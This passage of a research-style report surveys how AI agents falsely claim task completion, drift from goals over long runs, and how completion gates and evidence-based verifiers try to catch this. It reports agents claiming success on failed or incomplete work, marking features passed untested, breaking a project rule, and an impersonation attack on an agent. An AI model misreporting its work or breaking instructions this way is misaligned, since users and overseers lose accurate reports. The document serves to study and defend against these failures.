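That goes further than 14 runs can support. Seven of the 14 come from the legal task, where seven different models all stopped at between 0.80 and 0.87 with about 20 minutes left, so the cause probably lies in the task. It has 70 stages with graded answers, and an agent may well have answered all 70 and had no way of knowing which were wrong. It isn't clear that more time would have helped. A hidden test can also be stricter than the instruction, so an agent can fail it without missing a written requirement.

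The 110 early exits below 0.75 matter more for this subject. Kimi K2.6 stopped early with an average reward of 0.11, so most of the work was undone. The paper's term excludes such runs because it depends on the score, not on what the agent claimed. Reporting success at 0.11 is a far worse false completion than reporting it at 0.92.

### What agents claim when they stop

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the state of the systems they worked on. In AppWorld, one of its two benchmarks, coding agents carry out tasks in personal apps, and a database shows what they actually did. Among agents built to signal explicitly when they are done, 75.8% of failed runs ended with a claim of success.

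This is a share of failures, not of all runs, so an agent that fails one task in ten and always claims success would score 100% while misleading its user on 10% of tasks. It still means that when such an agent fails, it will usually tell the user it succeeded.

Longer reasoning didn't prevent false success. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, had the highest rate on the other benchmark, tau2-bench, at 79%. Its reasoning tended to justify the conclusion that the task was complete instead of testing it. Easier tasks had higher rates than hard ones because agents claimed completion after very little exploration. This fits the idea that a simple-looking request leads the agent to a simple target better than the idea that false completion comes from getting lost in difficult work.

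*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) uses a task with an unusually clear requirement, which is to review every file in a given set. Whether the agent opened a file is a matter of record, so nobody has to judge the quality of the review or guess at intent. The study covered eight commercial models in their makers' own command-line tools and four open models in a common harness. In 67.9% of runs, the agent didn't read every file. Of those incomplete runs, 80.4% ended in a misleading report, and the figure for individual models ranged from 59% to 96%. Multiplying the two gives

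0.679 × 0.804 = 0.55

so more than half of all the reviews were both incomplete and misreported. "Misleading" here includes reports that kept quiet about the gap as well as those that claimed a full review, so it is a broader category than false completion.

Agents that left files unread but claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read every file. Making the agent assign files to helper agents got more files read, but a large majority of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

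### Why refusing to let an agent stop is not enough

The obvious fix for agents that stop too soon is a completion gate, which blocks them from stopping until the task is complete. Cai and colleagues tested this with PushBench, the benchmark their count-based definitions of false completion and premature stopping come from. Completion in PushBench is a count, so a gate can let the agent stop exactly when it reaches the required number.

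PushBench has two families of tasks. In the first, the agent searches copies of three open-source Python projects for files that fit a description and submits their identifiers. This family has 36 tasks, with N set at 10, 25, 50 or 100. In the second, the agent works through a backlog of small jobs, such as checking a field in a data table or repairing a file's metadata, and a job counts once its checker accepts it. This family has 24 backlogs, with N between 3 and 20. Cai and colleagues kept the individual items fairly easy so that failures would reflect a lack of persistence more than a lack of skill. Each run has a step limit, from 30 for the smallest targets to 180 for 100 files.

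The study compared three versions of the harness. The standard one carries out whatever the agent decides, including stopping. The second adds a completion gate, which refuses to end the run while the count is below N, whether the agent says it is done or asks the user a question. The third has the gate and also tracks verified progress. In the file search, it records what the agent has submitted and which pages of results it has seen, removes duplicates, and shows the next unseen page when the agent repeats a search. In the backlog tasks, it records the status of each job, sends the agent back to the first unfinished one, and steers it towards running the checker after an edit.

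The table shows the share of tasks completed. Each pair of figures is for two simple agent designs, the researchers' own and one built with the LangGraph toolkit.

| Task family and model | Standard | Completion gate | Progress tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| File search, GPT-4.1 mini | 3% / 8% | 8% / 3% | 72% / 72% |
| File search, GPT-4.1 | 31% / 31% | 33% / 39% | 72% / 72% |
| File search, GPT-5.4 | 31% / 17% | 47% / 22% | 69% / 78% |
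| Backlog, GPT-4.1 mini | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 50% / 50% |
| Backlog, GPT-4.1 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 29% / 29% |
| Backlog, GPT-5.4 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 25% / 25% |

The gate did little because it changes when a run may end without changing what the agent does next. To find N items in B steps, an agent has to average at least

N / B

new valid items per step. For 100 files in 180 steps, that is 0.56. GPT-4.1 mini, in the standard LangGraph version, averaged 0.06. Most of its steps went on searches it had already made and files it had already submitted, and around nine in ten of its submissions were duplicates. The gate raised its average haul from 5.4 valid files to 6.4, when the average target was 46. Keeping such an agent at work for longer mostly produces more duplicates. With progress tracking the duplicates disappeared, and the rate rose to 0.78 per step.

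The backlog tasks show this even more plainly. With the standard harness and the researchers' own agent design, GPT-5.4 stopped early in 46% of runs and used up its steps in the other 54%. With the gate, it used up its steps in every run, but no jobs were accepted with or without the gate.

Unless the agent already knows how to use the extra time, a gate can only turn a false claim of completion into an admitted failure, which is still an improvement. In the file search, the gate also helped the strongest model more than the others.

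The gains from progress tracking need qualification because the controller does part of the work. Cai and colleagues tested its components separately, using GPT-4.1 with LangGraph. Removing duplicates did no better than the gate alone, at 39%. Remembering which pages the agent had seen raised success to 44%, and combining the two left it at 44%. Success reached 72% only with a buffer of documents that had turned up in searches, which the controller could apparently submit on the agent's behalf. The definition of success doesn't penalize wrong submissions, so a controller that submits freely has an advantage it wouldn't have in a task where mistakes were penalized. The experiment supports keeping track of verified progress, but it doesn't show that a plain list of what remains would do as well.

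The zeros in the backlog rows are also suspicious, because an agent that can't get a single easy job accepted has a more basic problem than stopping. Many of these runs got stuck inspecting files and never submitted anything. Cai and colleagues conclude from the zeros that a stronger model alone doesn't solve the stopping problem. But on a similar set of coding jobs, the same bare designs also scored zero, while Aider, an established coding tool, completed 92% with no progress tracking. Much of the failure is therefore due to the bare designs, and users of finished products shouldn't expect results that bad.

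Cai and colleagues also gave the agents one of two general-purpose memory systems, which stored their earlier actions but didn't track progress. With GPT-5.4, both systems reached 72% in the file search, about the same as the tracking controller, but with GPT-4.1 mini, neither exceeded 6%.

One of these memory systems also produced the only false completions in the backlog family, in 4 of 24 runs with each of the two older models. In the file search, 36% and 42% of those models' runs with the same system fell into none of the reported categories (success, stopping early or running out of steps), so they were probably false completions too. An agent reading a record of its own progress is in much the same position as a fresh session that inherits a project, so these results weakly suggest that such records can make unfinished work look finished. GPT-5.4 showed no sign of this.

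### Finished products and newer models

To test conditions closer to ordinary use, Cai and colleagues gave the larger file searches to Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to Codex running GPT-5.4. Both agents could check their current count with the verifier at any time, and both had instructions to continue until they reached the target. Each completed 7 of 9 tasks at 50 files and 3 of 9 at 100. A longer prompt with instructions to keep a checklist of accepted files, rejected files and the number remaining did not change the success rates. With nine tasks per condition, these figures are rough, but the fall from 7 to 3 appeared with both agents and both prompts.

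These results are better evidence of how runs fail than of how often current models fail. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports gains in long-horizon knowledge work, and GPT-6 Astra has replaced GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the stronger models in Li and colleagues' comparison. Honesty may also be improving. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of the system card for Opus 5's predecessor, the blogger thezvi judged that model considerably more honest across the board, especially when working as an agent.

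Honesty alone wouldn't repair a plan like the one for the path function, though, and test results for new models need careful interpretation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment evaluations doesn't establish reliability across settings. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies in which researchers tried to make agents misbehave, illustrates why. Several people tried to impersonate an agent's owner and failed, until one of them succeeded.

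## Goal drift in long runs and its relation to early completion

After several hours, a few summaries and a dozen messages, an agent may no longer be working towards what the user asked for. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) calls this goal drift and defines it as "an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time". Drift resembles finishing against a weaker goal, and one can lead to the other, but most of the evidence on drift comes from experiments in which the agent doesn't decide when to stop.

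### A fund manager under pressure

Arike and colleagues had agents manage a stock portfolio at a fictional investment firm. The system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) gave each agent a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it held. Each step covered one quarter, in which the agent read forecasts and news and could buy and sell stocks. High-emission stocks typically grew by 8–11% a quarter and low-emission ones by less than 2%, so the agent could not buy stocks that had both high growth and low emissions.

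The pressure came from emails and news stories. Pension funds complained about poor returns, and rival funds did well after dropping their environmental rules, but nobody told the agent to change its goal. In a harder version, the agent first had to maximize profits until the firm reached $5 billion in assets, then switch to cutting emissions without a reminder. The profit phase lasted from 2 to 64 quarters, and the longest runs filled more than 100,000 tokens of context.

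The main score compares each run with a baseline run that had no pressure:

GD_actions = φ_b − φ_e

Here φ_e is the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks matching its goal, and φ_b is the same share in the baseline run. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into matching stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. A second score, GD_inaction, measures what the agent failed to sell. It is the share of the final portfolio still in stocks bought for the temporary goal, minus the same share in the baseline. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and any negative difference counts as 0.

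All four models drifted under pressure when the prompt only stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make profits. A firmer prompt, which called profit the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore emissions, removed nearly all of the drift. However, every baseline run used the firmer prompt, so the higher scores under the weaker prompt may partly reflect its wording rather than the pressure. For example, a fund manager told only to maximize profits could reasonably think that it should still respond to angry clients.

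The firmer prompt was no longer enough to prevent drift when the models were given a temporary goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, even without pressure. Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly bought the right stocks after the switch but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought against its goal in 240 runs and showed only slight drift through inaction. These 2024 models have long since been replaced, and Arike and colleagues advised against using the test to compare later models.

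Their experiments on the causes of drift have held up better. When they replaced the temporary phase with a single repeated token that filled the same amount of context, most drift scores fell sharply, so distance from the instructions didn't explain much. The researchers then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of such replies, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behavior. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations with the original drift weren't statistically significant. The test is also imprecise, because an agent that copies random strings can't trade at all, and the score counts that as drift.

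### Drift that passes from one agent to another

If agents copy their own past behavior, they might copy another agent's too. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this in the same simulation with newer models. They scored the agent's current holdings instead of its cumulative purchases, so that an agent could recover:

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / B

where A is the money in stocks that match the goal, M the money in stocks that don't, and B the total budget. A score of 0 means full adherence and 1 means complete drift.

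Every model except GPT-4o mini stayed at zero drift, apart from minor fluctuations, during 30 quarters of direct pressure. The researchers then took the record of a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had each newer model continue from it for ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both resisted the pressure on their own, continued the drift and generally made it worse. Models that reason at length before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. When the record also included a 32-quarter temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero.

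Many of these agents had identified the right goal. In a run with a temporary goal and no inherited record, Qwen3 wrote that profit was now its sole objective and that two low-emission stocks were dragging down returns. It then kept the stocks because it had "no explicit sell orders".

Menon and colleagues stated the goal more clearly by adding a line to the system prompt saying that the whole budget, including money already invested, had to serve it. GPT-5 mini went from struggling to adhere to the goal to doing so consistently. Most other models improved slightly or not at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did marginally worse. The original instructions were in context throughout, and the study didn't test reminding the agent of the goal halfway through.

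All the takeovers in the pressure test used the same GPT-4o mini record, so a different record might have been easier or harder to recover from. In a second simulation, in which agents ordered an emergency-room queue, most models recovered from an inherited record. A coding agent that starts a fresh session usually gets notes and files rather than a full transcript, and nobody has shown that drift passes through notes in the same way. The pressure test still makes it unsafe to assume that a stronger model will correct a weaker one's drift when it takes over.

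### Drift and false completion can occur separately

The simulation runs for a fixed number of quarters, so its agents never have to judge whether they are done. These experiments measure how agents behave when two goals compete, not what target they use to decide they are done, and neither study counted false completions. The link between goal drift and early completion is therefore an inference.

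| Goal drift? | False completion? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | An agent repairs three failing tests, as the user asked, and reports that they pass |
| No | Yes | The path function, whose plan was too weak before any code existed |
| Yes | No | GPT-4o mini buys the wrong stocks quarter after quarter and never claims to be finished |
| Yes | Yes | A coding agent stops following a standing rule and reports each new feature as done |

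In the narrower sense of goal drift, an agent's goal changes during the run. The agent in the path task kept the goal it had set in its plan, so someone watching that run for changes would have found none. Drift could also be defined to include the agent's mistake in planning, its first step, but that definition would cover every misreading of a request.

The last row is based on an experiment in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026). A coding agent worked through 12 feature requests in a payment system. A project file contained a rule to save time by relying on a stored login check instead of checking the user's credentials again, but the code also contained arguments, written as comments, that this was insecure. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but was breaking it in every run by the ninth request. Claude Haiku 4.5 never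 broke it, and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it in only one run of ten.

The project file was part of the specification, and GPT-5 mini was no longer meeting it, though many programmers would agree with its choice. Whether these were false completions depends on what the agent told the user, but Saebo and colleagues scored the code, not the agent's reports. In another of their scenarios, Grok Code Fast 1 openly said that it was exporting user records "without anonymization", against its instructions, so the user could at least notice the violation.

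### How drift can lead to early completion

An agent whose goal has drifted can work for hours without stopping early. Drift leads to early completion when the new goal is easier to finish than the original.

The best-measured route to goal drift begins when a summary replaces the user's request. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that any later summary then has no other record of the earlier work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) followed three rules through this process. The agent had to rebuild a command-line program from its documentation and a copy it could run but not read. It was not allowed to copy the original, use the internet, or wrap the original or derive its version from it.

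On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93 and the thirtieth left out 2.65, even though the instructions for writing the summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Models differed widely. A typical summary by GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 of the rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover what to build by rereading its own files, whereas a rule such as "don't touch the payment code" may exist only in the conversation. After compaction, the agent's completion target is therefore likely to describe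 the product fairly well but omit some of the prohibitions. The agent could then deliver every feature and call the job done after breaking a rule that is no longer in its context.

That last step is plausible, but the study didn't demonstrate it. Agents that broke the rules of the rebuilding task started doing so before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they started. Task scores for the two models with million-token windows also barely changed with compaction frequency. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) is less reassuring. It took successful runs, compacted the context partway through and tested whether an agent could still complete the original task. Claude Opus 5, the strongest model tested, did so 68.5% of the time, and the average was 56.7%. Some of those failures may be unrelated to the summary, since an agent that succeeds once won't always succeed again.

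A subgoal can also replace the main goal. Menon and colleagues give the example of a literature review done as part of a research project. An agent that spends most of its run on the review has a context full of searching and note-taking, and if it copies that pattern, it may treat a finished review as a finished project. The nearest experimental equivalent is the temporary goal in the trading simulation. Two quarters after it should have switched to profits, GPT-4o mini was still planning how to strengthen its low-emission holdings. It carried on with its temporary goal, but a literature review has an end, and an agent that reaches it may stop before the project is complete.

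In the third route, the plan becomes the only text the agent consults. Deng's system came close to this, since only the plan's checks decided when to move on. If an agent also drops difficult items from its plan as it works, its goal becomes weaker, though each revision can look sensible on its own. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes drift in general as emerging "gradually from locally plausible actions", and adds that a check before completion may catch it only after the agent has spent a lot of effort.

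### Why a drifted agent passes its own check

A check at the end catches drift only if it uses the right text. Suppose a request has ten requirements and the agent's target has lost three of them. The agent works until the other seven are met, then reviews its work against the target, and everything passes. If it had kept all ten and met them, everything would also have passed. In symbols,

P(pass | drifted) ≈ P(pass | not drifted)

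When a self-check is equally likely to pass whether or not a run has drifted, a pass is no evidence either way. If a third of such runs have drifted, about a third of the runs that pass have drifted too. Repeating the check or doing it more carefully doesn't change this. The self-check may still be worth doing, because it can catch mistakes in the seven requirements it covers, but it can't reveal the missing three.

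An agent that has drifted can sometimes still state its original goal when asked, and sometimes that is enough to make it return to that goal. Arike and colleagues asked agents at the end of their simulations what goal they were following. In one run, GPT-4o answered that it was supposed to be cutting emissions, reviewed its portfolio and picked out two heavy emitters to sell. In a test by Menon and colleagues in which the system prompt changed partway through, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning noticed that its holdings were the opposite of what the prompt now required, and set out to sell them all.

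In both cases the agent compared its work with the original or current instructions rather than the target it had been pursuing. So the objection narrows the argument but doesn't refute it. A self-check misses drift when it relies on the drifted target, but an agent that still has the original instructions can do better by checking against them.

Whether an agent still has the original goal depends on the kind of drift. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes commitment drift, in which the goal is absent from later contexts, from binding drift, in which the goal is still there but the model no longer connects it to the thing it refers to. If an agent with commitment drift is asked for the original goal after several compactions, it can only repeat the version in the latest summary, probably with complete confidence.

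A model may drift from its goal even when the goal is still in its context and it can recall it. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models 38 research briefs, each with five to eight firm constraints, such as a budget or a minimum sample size. Over six turns, a simulated user asked for changes such as making the proposal more novel or adding a component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the brief in a separate copy of the conversation. The restatements were 97% accurate overall, and the conversations never filled more than about 6% of the context window, so forgetting can't have caused the drift that followed.

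Models often restated the constraints correctly but still broke or stretched at least one in their final proposals. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of runs where this happened ranged from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 93% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as judge, it ranged from 42% to 99%. The Opus judge scored 91% of these cases as a constraint stretched rather than violated. Human raters, who didn't know which model or condition they were seeing, found an outright violation in 8% of proposals written in one attempt and 37% of those written under pressure.

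The models also had to end with a checklist of the constraints, which provides the most direct evidence about self-checks. Among the five commercial models, the judge found 282 constraints that a final proposal had stretched or violated. Most of these appeared on the model's own checklist, nearly always marked as met, and no checklist flagged any of them. The checklists came from the original brief rather than a drifted target, so having the right text in view isn't sufficient either. The model also has to compare its proposal with that text, and here the models seem to have marked constraints as met without doing so.

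Reminders had mixed results. Kruthof had the models revisit the brief after the second and fourth turns. The share of runs in which the model knew a constraint but broke it fell from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B and from 99% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but hardly changed for Llama-3.3-70B or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

The pattern may not carry over to code, because research proposals have no tests to fail and a model that keeps adding components at the user's request may just be obeying the latest message. In a small pilot on coding briefs, Flash-Lite missed a constraint in 19 of 20 single attempts, before there was any pressure. This resembles the path function more than drift.

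### What handovers do to ten requirements

An illustrative calculation shows how much rereading the original could help. Suppose a request has ten requirements, and each time the agent passes its work on through a summary or a set of notes, every requirement has a 0.98 chance of surviving. Assume that requirements are lost independently and that a lost one never comes back, because the next summary is written from the last. After k handovers, the expected number left is

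10 × 0.98^k

and the chance that all ten are left is

0.98^(10k)

| Handovers | Average number left | Chance that all ten are left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 82% |
| 5 | 9.0 | 36% |
| 10 | 8.2 | 13% |
| 20 | 6.7 | 1.8% |

Now suppose that after the twentieth handover, the agent goes back to the original request and reads it with the same error rate. The chance that it picks up all ten requirements is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, the same as after a single handover. The improvement comes entirely from skipping the chain of copies.

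This calculation also assumes that requirements are lost independently. If they tend to survive or disappear together, the average number left after 20 handovers is still 6.7, but the chance of keeping all ten could be as high as 67%. A 2% loss rate is optimistic compared with the real sessions, where a single summary dropped 19% of users' instructions.

The loss rate probably also varies from one summary to the next. In the rebuilding task, 69% of the rules survived the first summary, and 36% were left by the tenth. If every summary had kept 69% of what remained, less than 3% would have been left by then. The difference is probably because models vary. GPT-5.3-Codex lost nearly everything early on, while Opus 4.6 kept most of the rules throughout. If a model summarizes badly, most of the loss may happen at the first handover, so an agent that waits until the end of a long run to reread the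 request would work from a poor copy for most of the run.

Rereading the original specification at every handover avoids this, because an agent that misses a requirement in one session can catch it in the next. The harness has to keep the user's exact words where compaction can't overwrite them.

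## How to check a result against the original specification

Keeping the user's exact words safe only helps if somebody, or some program, later compares the finished work with them. The comparison has six steps:

1. Store the request word for word where the agent can read it but not edit it.
2. Split it into separate requirements.
3. Decide what evidence would show that each requirement is met.
4. Collect that evidence from the finished work, not from the agent's account of it.
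5. If evidence is missing, refuse the claim of completion and name the requirements that lack it.
6. Let the run end as "not finished" if the agent can't get any further.

Real systems tend to do some of these well and skimp on others. The path function is small enough to go through all six.

### The steps applied to the path function

Deng's system already kept the request in a saved file, but no step used it to judge the result.

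Splitting the request gives six requirements. The function must reject five kinds of path, and it must also join an ordinary file name to the folder. The last requirement is easy to overlook because it isn't on the list of paths to reject. Each requirement needs at least one check that would give a different result if the function failed it.

| Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Joins an ordinary name to the folder | "notes.txt" returns the path to notes.txt inside the folder |
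| Rejects ".." | "../secret.txt" raises an error |
| Rejects absolute paths | "/etc/passwd" raises an error |
| Rejects symlinks | A link inside the folder that points outside it raises an error |
| Rejects drive letters | "C:/secret.txt" raises an error |
| Rejects NUL bytes | A name with a NUL byte in the middle raises an error |

The first row matters because a function that raises an error on every input passes the other five. The symlink row takes the most effort. A checker can write the other bad paths as plain text, but a symlink has an ordinary name, so the checker has to create a real one on the disk. One example per row is weak evidence, because a function could reject "../secret.txt" and still accept "photos/../../secret.txt".

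The checker loads the function the agent delivered and calls it with these inputs. It doesn't rely on the agent's test log, which may come from an earlier version of the code.

If the function fails, the refusal should name the faults, for example "the function still accepts symlinks, drive letters and NUL bytes". A bare "not complete" leaves the agent to guess what to fix, and PushBench showed that agents gain little from being kept at work when they don't know what to do next.

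The last step matters when the agent can't supply the evidence. For example, some Windows accounts aren't allowed to create symlinks, so an agent running under one can't test that row. If the harness accepts only "complete", the agent will either run until its budget is gone or find a way to make the check pass. If the agent can also end the run as unfinished, it can report that five requirements are met and one is untested, so the user knows what to look at.

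### Evidence-Carrying Termination

In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) built a strict version of this check, called Evidence-Carrying Termination (ECT), for tasks in which an agent answers questions with figures it gets from tools. The agent may end its run as complete only if a program can trace every part of the answer back to recorded evidence.

The program works from three documents. The trusted requirements, R, list every answer that the task calls for. For each answer they also give the people, places or dates it concerns, how many pieces of evidence it needs, and which calculations the agent may use. The agent doesn't write R. The ledger, E, holds a receipt for each tool call, with the value that came back, what it was about, and whether the call succeeded. The agent writes the certificate, C, when it wants to stop. Each claim in it has the form

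(slot, value, evidence IDs, transform)

where the slot is one of the required answers, the evidence IDs point to receipts in the ledger, and the transform is the calculation that leads from the receipts to the value.

Suppose a user asks how much a shop's sales rose from March to April and which product sold best in April. R then has two slots. The ledger has receipts for sales of 1,200 in March and 1,500 in April. The agent claims a rise of 300, cites both receipts and names subtraction as the transform.

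The verifier goes through the certificate in a fixed order:

1. The certificate must belong to this task and this ledger. The verifier compares digests, which are short fingerprints of the data, so it would notice a changed record.
2. Every required slot must be filled, with no forbidden extras.
3. Every receipt that the agent cites must exist and come from a successful, validated call.
4. The receipts must concern the right shop and the right months, and there must be the right number of them.
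5. R must allow the calculation.
6. Redoing the calculation must give the claimed value, within a set tolerance.

The result is

V(C, E, R) ∈ {complete, continue}

and a single failure anywhere is enough for "continue", along with a code for the reason. So is a crash in the verifier itself. In the example, a certificate without the best-selling product fails at the second check, a receipt from a different shop fails at the fourth, and a claimed rise of 400 fails at the last. No language model takes part, so the same three documents always give the same verdict.

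A run can still end as "stuck" after a "continue" result. A separate rule determines when this is allowed, because a failed check doesn't prove that the agent has run out of things to try.

Liu first tested ECT on 36 synthetic tasks, each frozen at the moment of decision. Each task also had eight spoiled versions, with flaws such as a missing answer, evidence about the wrong thing, or a failed tool call hidden under a success message. ECT accepted all 36 clean cases and none of the 288 spoiled ones. The main alternative, a critic taken from an existing agent codebase, accepted 252 of the spoiled cases.

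That comparison overstates ECT's advantage. The critic's code has shortcuts for cases that look finished, and they decided every one of these cases without calling a model. The critic accepted exactly as many spoiled cases as a policy of taking the agent's word. A language model that read the whole record accepted far fewer, 56, but it also failed to accept half of the clean cases. Liu also designed the faults to match the checks and acknowledges that this favors ECT, so the zero mostly shows that the program works as Liu wrote it.

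A reference policy with access to the correct answers still accepted 144 of the spoiled cases, presumably because half of the faults ruin the evidence but leave the answer right. When Liu removed the check that every slot is filled, ECT accepted all 36 cases with a missing answer, because no other check caught them. Removing the check for forged receipts made no difference, because other checks caught those cases.

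The live test used 22 new tasks. Each policy ran every task three times from a point where the work was complete and three times from a point where it wasn't, for 66 runs of each kind. The critic now had its full controller, which can try once to recover when it is stuck.

| Policy | Premature stops (of 66 incomplete starts) | Needless refusals (of 66 complete starts) | Supported completions (of 132) |
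|---|---|---|---|
| Critic with its controller | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| Language model reading the full record | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| ECT | 0 | 0 | 97 |

ECT and the controller both accepted all 66 runs that started complete, so they differed only on the runs that started incomplete. Among those, the controller stopped prematurely on 40 and reached a properly supported answer on 26. ECT never stopped prematurely, but it reached a supported answer on only 31 and left the other 35 unfinished. The statistical interval for that difference of five begins at zero. This is a large improvement for users, but much more because the agent no longer presents unfinished work as done than because it finishes more tasks. ECT needed about one extra decision per run and cost about a quarter of a cent more.

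The tasks were synthetic and came in only six forms, such as lookups, totals and rankings, and the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is well behind current models. More basically, and with any model, Liu's guarantee assumes that R states what the user wants done and that the ledger is accurate. For the path function, somebody would have to write the six slots. An R written by the weak planner would contain only one slot, for a raised error, and ECT would certify the defective function.

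### StateAct's finish gate

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for agents that operate desktop software such as spreadsheets, calendars and email, mostly by running code on the underlying files instead of clicking on the screen. When the main agent says it has finished, the harness opens a fresh model session, called the finish gate, to check the work. The gate gets access to the machine and the task in the user's exact words, which it has to split into parts itself. It can run commands, read files and query web pages, but the file editor is blocked. It doesn't see the main agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping, or the expected answers. If it rejects the work, it identifies the gap and the main agent goes back to fix it, up to three times.

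The gate has to find what the task asked for and base its verdict on that. It rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent made. In one example, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A copy in the Downloads folder held all 14, but the calendar's store held eight. An agent that reviewed its copy would have found no problem, but the gate checked the store and rejected the work. With the path function, the agent's test file and its log of passing tests would count as side files, so the gate would have to examine the function itself.

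Yang and colleagues ran StateAct with Claude Opus 4.8 on the 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long desktop jobs. In three of them the agent never declared that it was finished. The final verdicts on the other 105 were:

| | Fully correct result | Imperfect result |
|---|---|---|
| Gate passed it | 28 | 68 |
| Gate rejected it | 1 | 8 |

The gate's rejections were nearly always right, but it let through 68 of the 76 imperfect results. These figures count only final verdicts, so they leave out problems that the agent fixed after an earlier rejection. The gate sent the agent back at least once on 28 tasks, and six of those ended fully correct. When the researchers switched the gate off, fully correct results fell from 29 tasks to 25, and the average partial score fell from 61.6% to 57.5%. A difference of four tasks out of 108 could be partly luck, but a drop is what one would expect.

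The researchers' audit found that inspecting the files could have revealed only 14 of the 68 misses, such as a result saved in the wrong place. Most of the others were wrong values or misread instructions. If a gate reads the same source in the same way as the agent, it gets the same wrong value and finds that the two match. The paper concludes that a gate without the right answers can check whether a result exists, is saved and has the right form, but not whether its values are correct.

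In a slightly more encouraging example from the paper, an agent had to fill in the status of 40 sales leads. The gate worked out all 40 again from the source and found that one status came from an outdated record. The agent then used a newer email, and the final result was fully correct. So the gate can catch a wrong value when it redoes the work and happens to read the source better than the agent did.

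The path function looks like a good case for such a gate because the missing requirements are written plainly in the request, though this is a guess, since the tasks studied were desktop tasks. The gate also doesn't have to write down its requirements, so if it reduced five rejections to one, as the planner did, a user would see only a pass.

### A list on which everything starts as failing

Anthropic's feature list of November 2025 puts the requirements in a file. Two of the company's engineers, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), explain how it works in their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*. The first session turns the request into a list of features. Each entry has a description, test steps, and a field called "passes", which starts as false. Every later session picks one feature still marked false, builds it, tests it in a browser, and sets the field to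 true only if it works. The harness keeps opening new sessions until every entry is true. The list for a copy of the claude.ai website had more than 200 features, according to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*.

Every entry starts as false, so a feature that one session forgets still counts as unfinished in the next, but only if the list stays intact. According to panqiwei's summary of the design, coding sessions may change the "passes" field but may not delete or reword a test. The team also chose the JSON data format because its models were less likely to overwrite it than ordinary formatted text. Neither the rule nor the format prevents forbidden edits, but a harness could reverse them by comparing the file before and after each session and undoing every change outside the "passes" field.

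The coding agent still sets that field itself, so "true" is only the agent's claim that the feature works. In *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, ericfode notes that agents often marked features as complete without trying them in the running application. Anthropic's later harness has a separate evaluator check the work by opening the application and using it. Before any code is written, the builder proposes what it will build and how to test it, and the evaluator objects to weak tests and missing cases until they agree. They agreed on 27 criteria for the level editor of the retro game maker. The harness also regularly shows both of them the product specification again. But a planning model wrote that specification from the user's short request, so comparing the work with it can't reveal what the planner left out or changed.

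A detailed list can also do harm. Wilson said the hundreds of entries from the first session could commit later sessions to the first session's mistaken design decisions. To avoid this, the list should state what the user asked for, not how to achieve it. For the path function, it should include "Rejects symlinks" but not "Resolves the path with Python's realpath function", because the user never asked for that method and another may be better.

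### The /goal commands

Ordinary users can now set a completion gate by typing a command. The user states a condition, and the agent keeps working until that condition is met. Willison (2026) reported in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* that OpenAI added the /goal command to Codex on 30 April 2026. Anthropic's version for Claude Code followed on 11 May, according to Inventive HQ.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code uses a second model to decide whether the goal's condition is met. After each turn, the harness sends this small, fast model the condition and the conversation so far. The model classifies the condition as met, not yet met or impossible, and gives a short reason. If the condition is not yet met, the agent gets the reason as guidance for the next turn. If it is impossible, the harness records the goal as failed and stops, so the run can end without falsely claiming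 success. The user can also add a limit, such as stopping after 20 turns.

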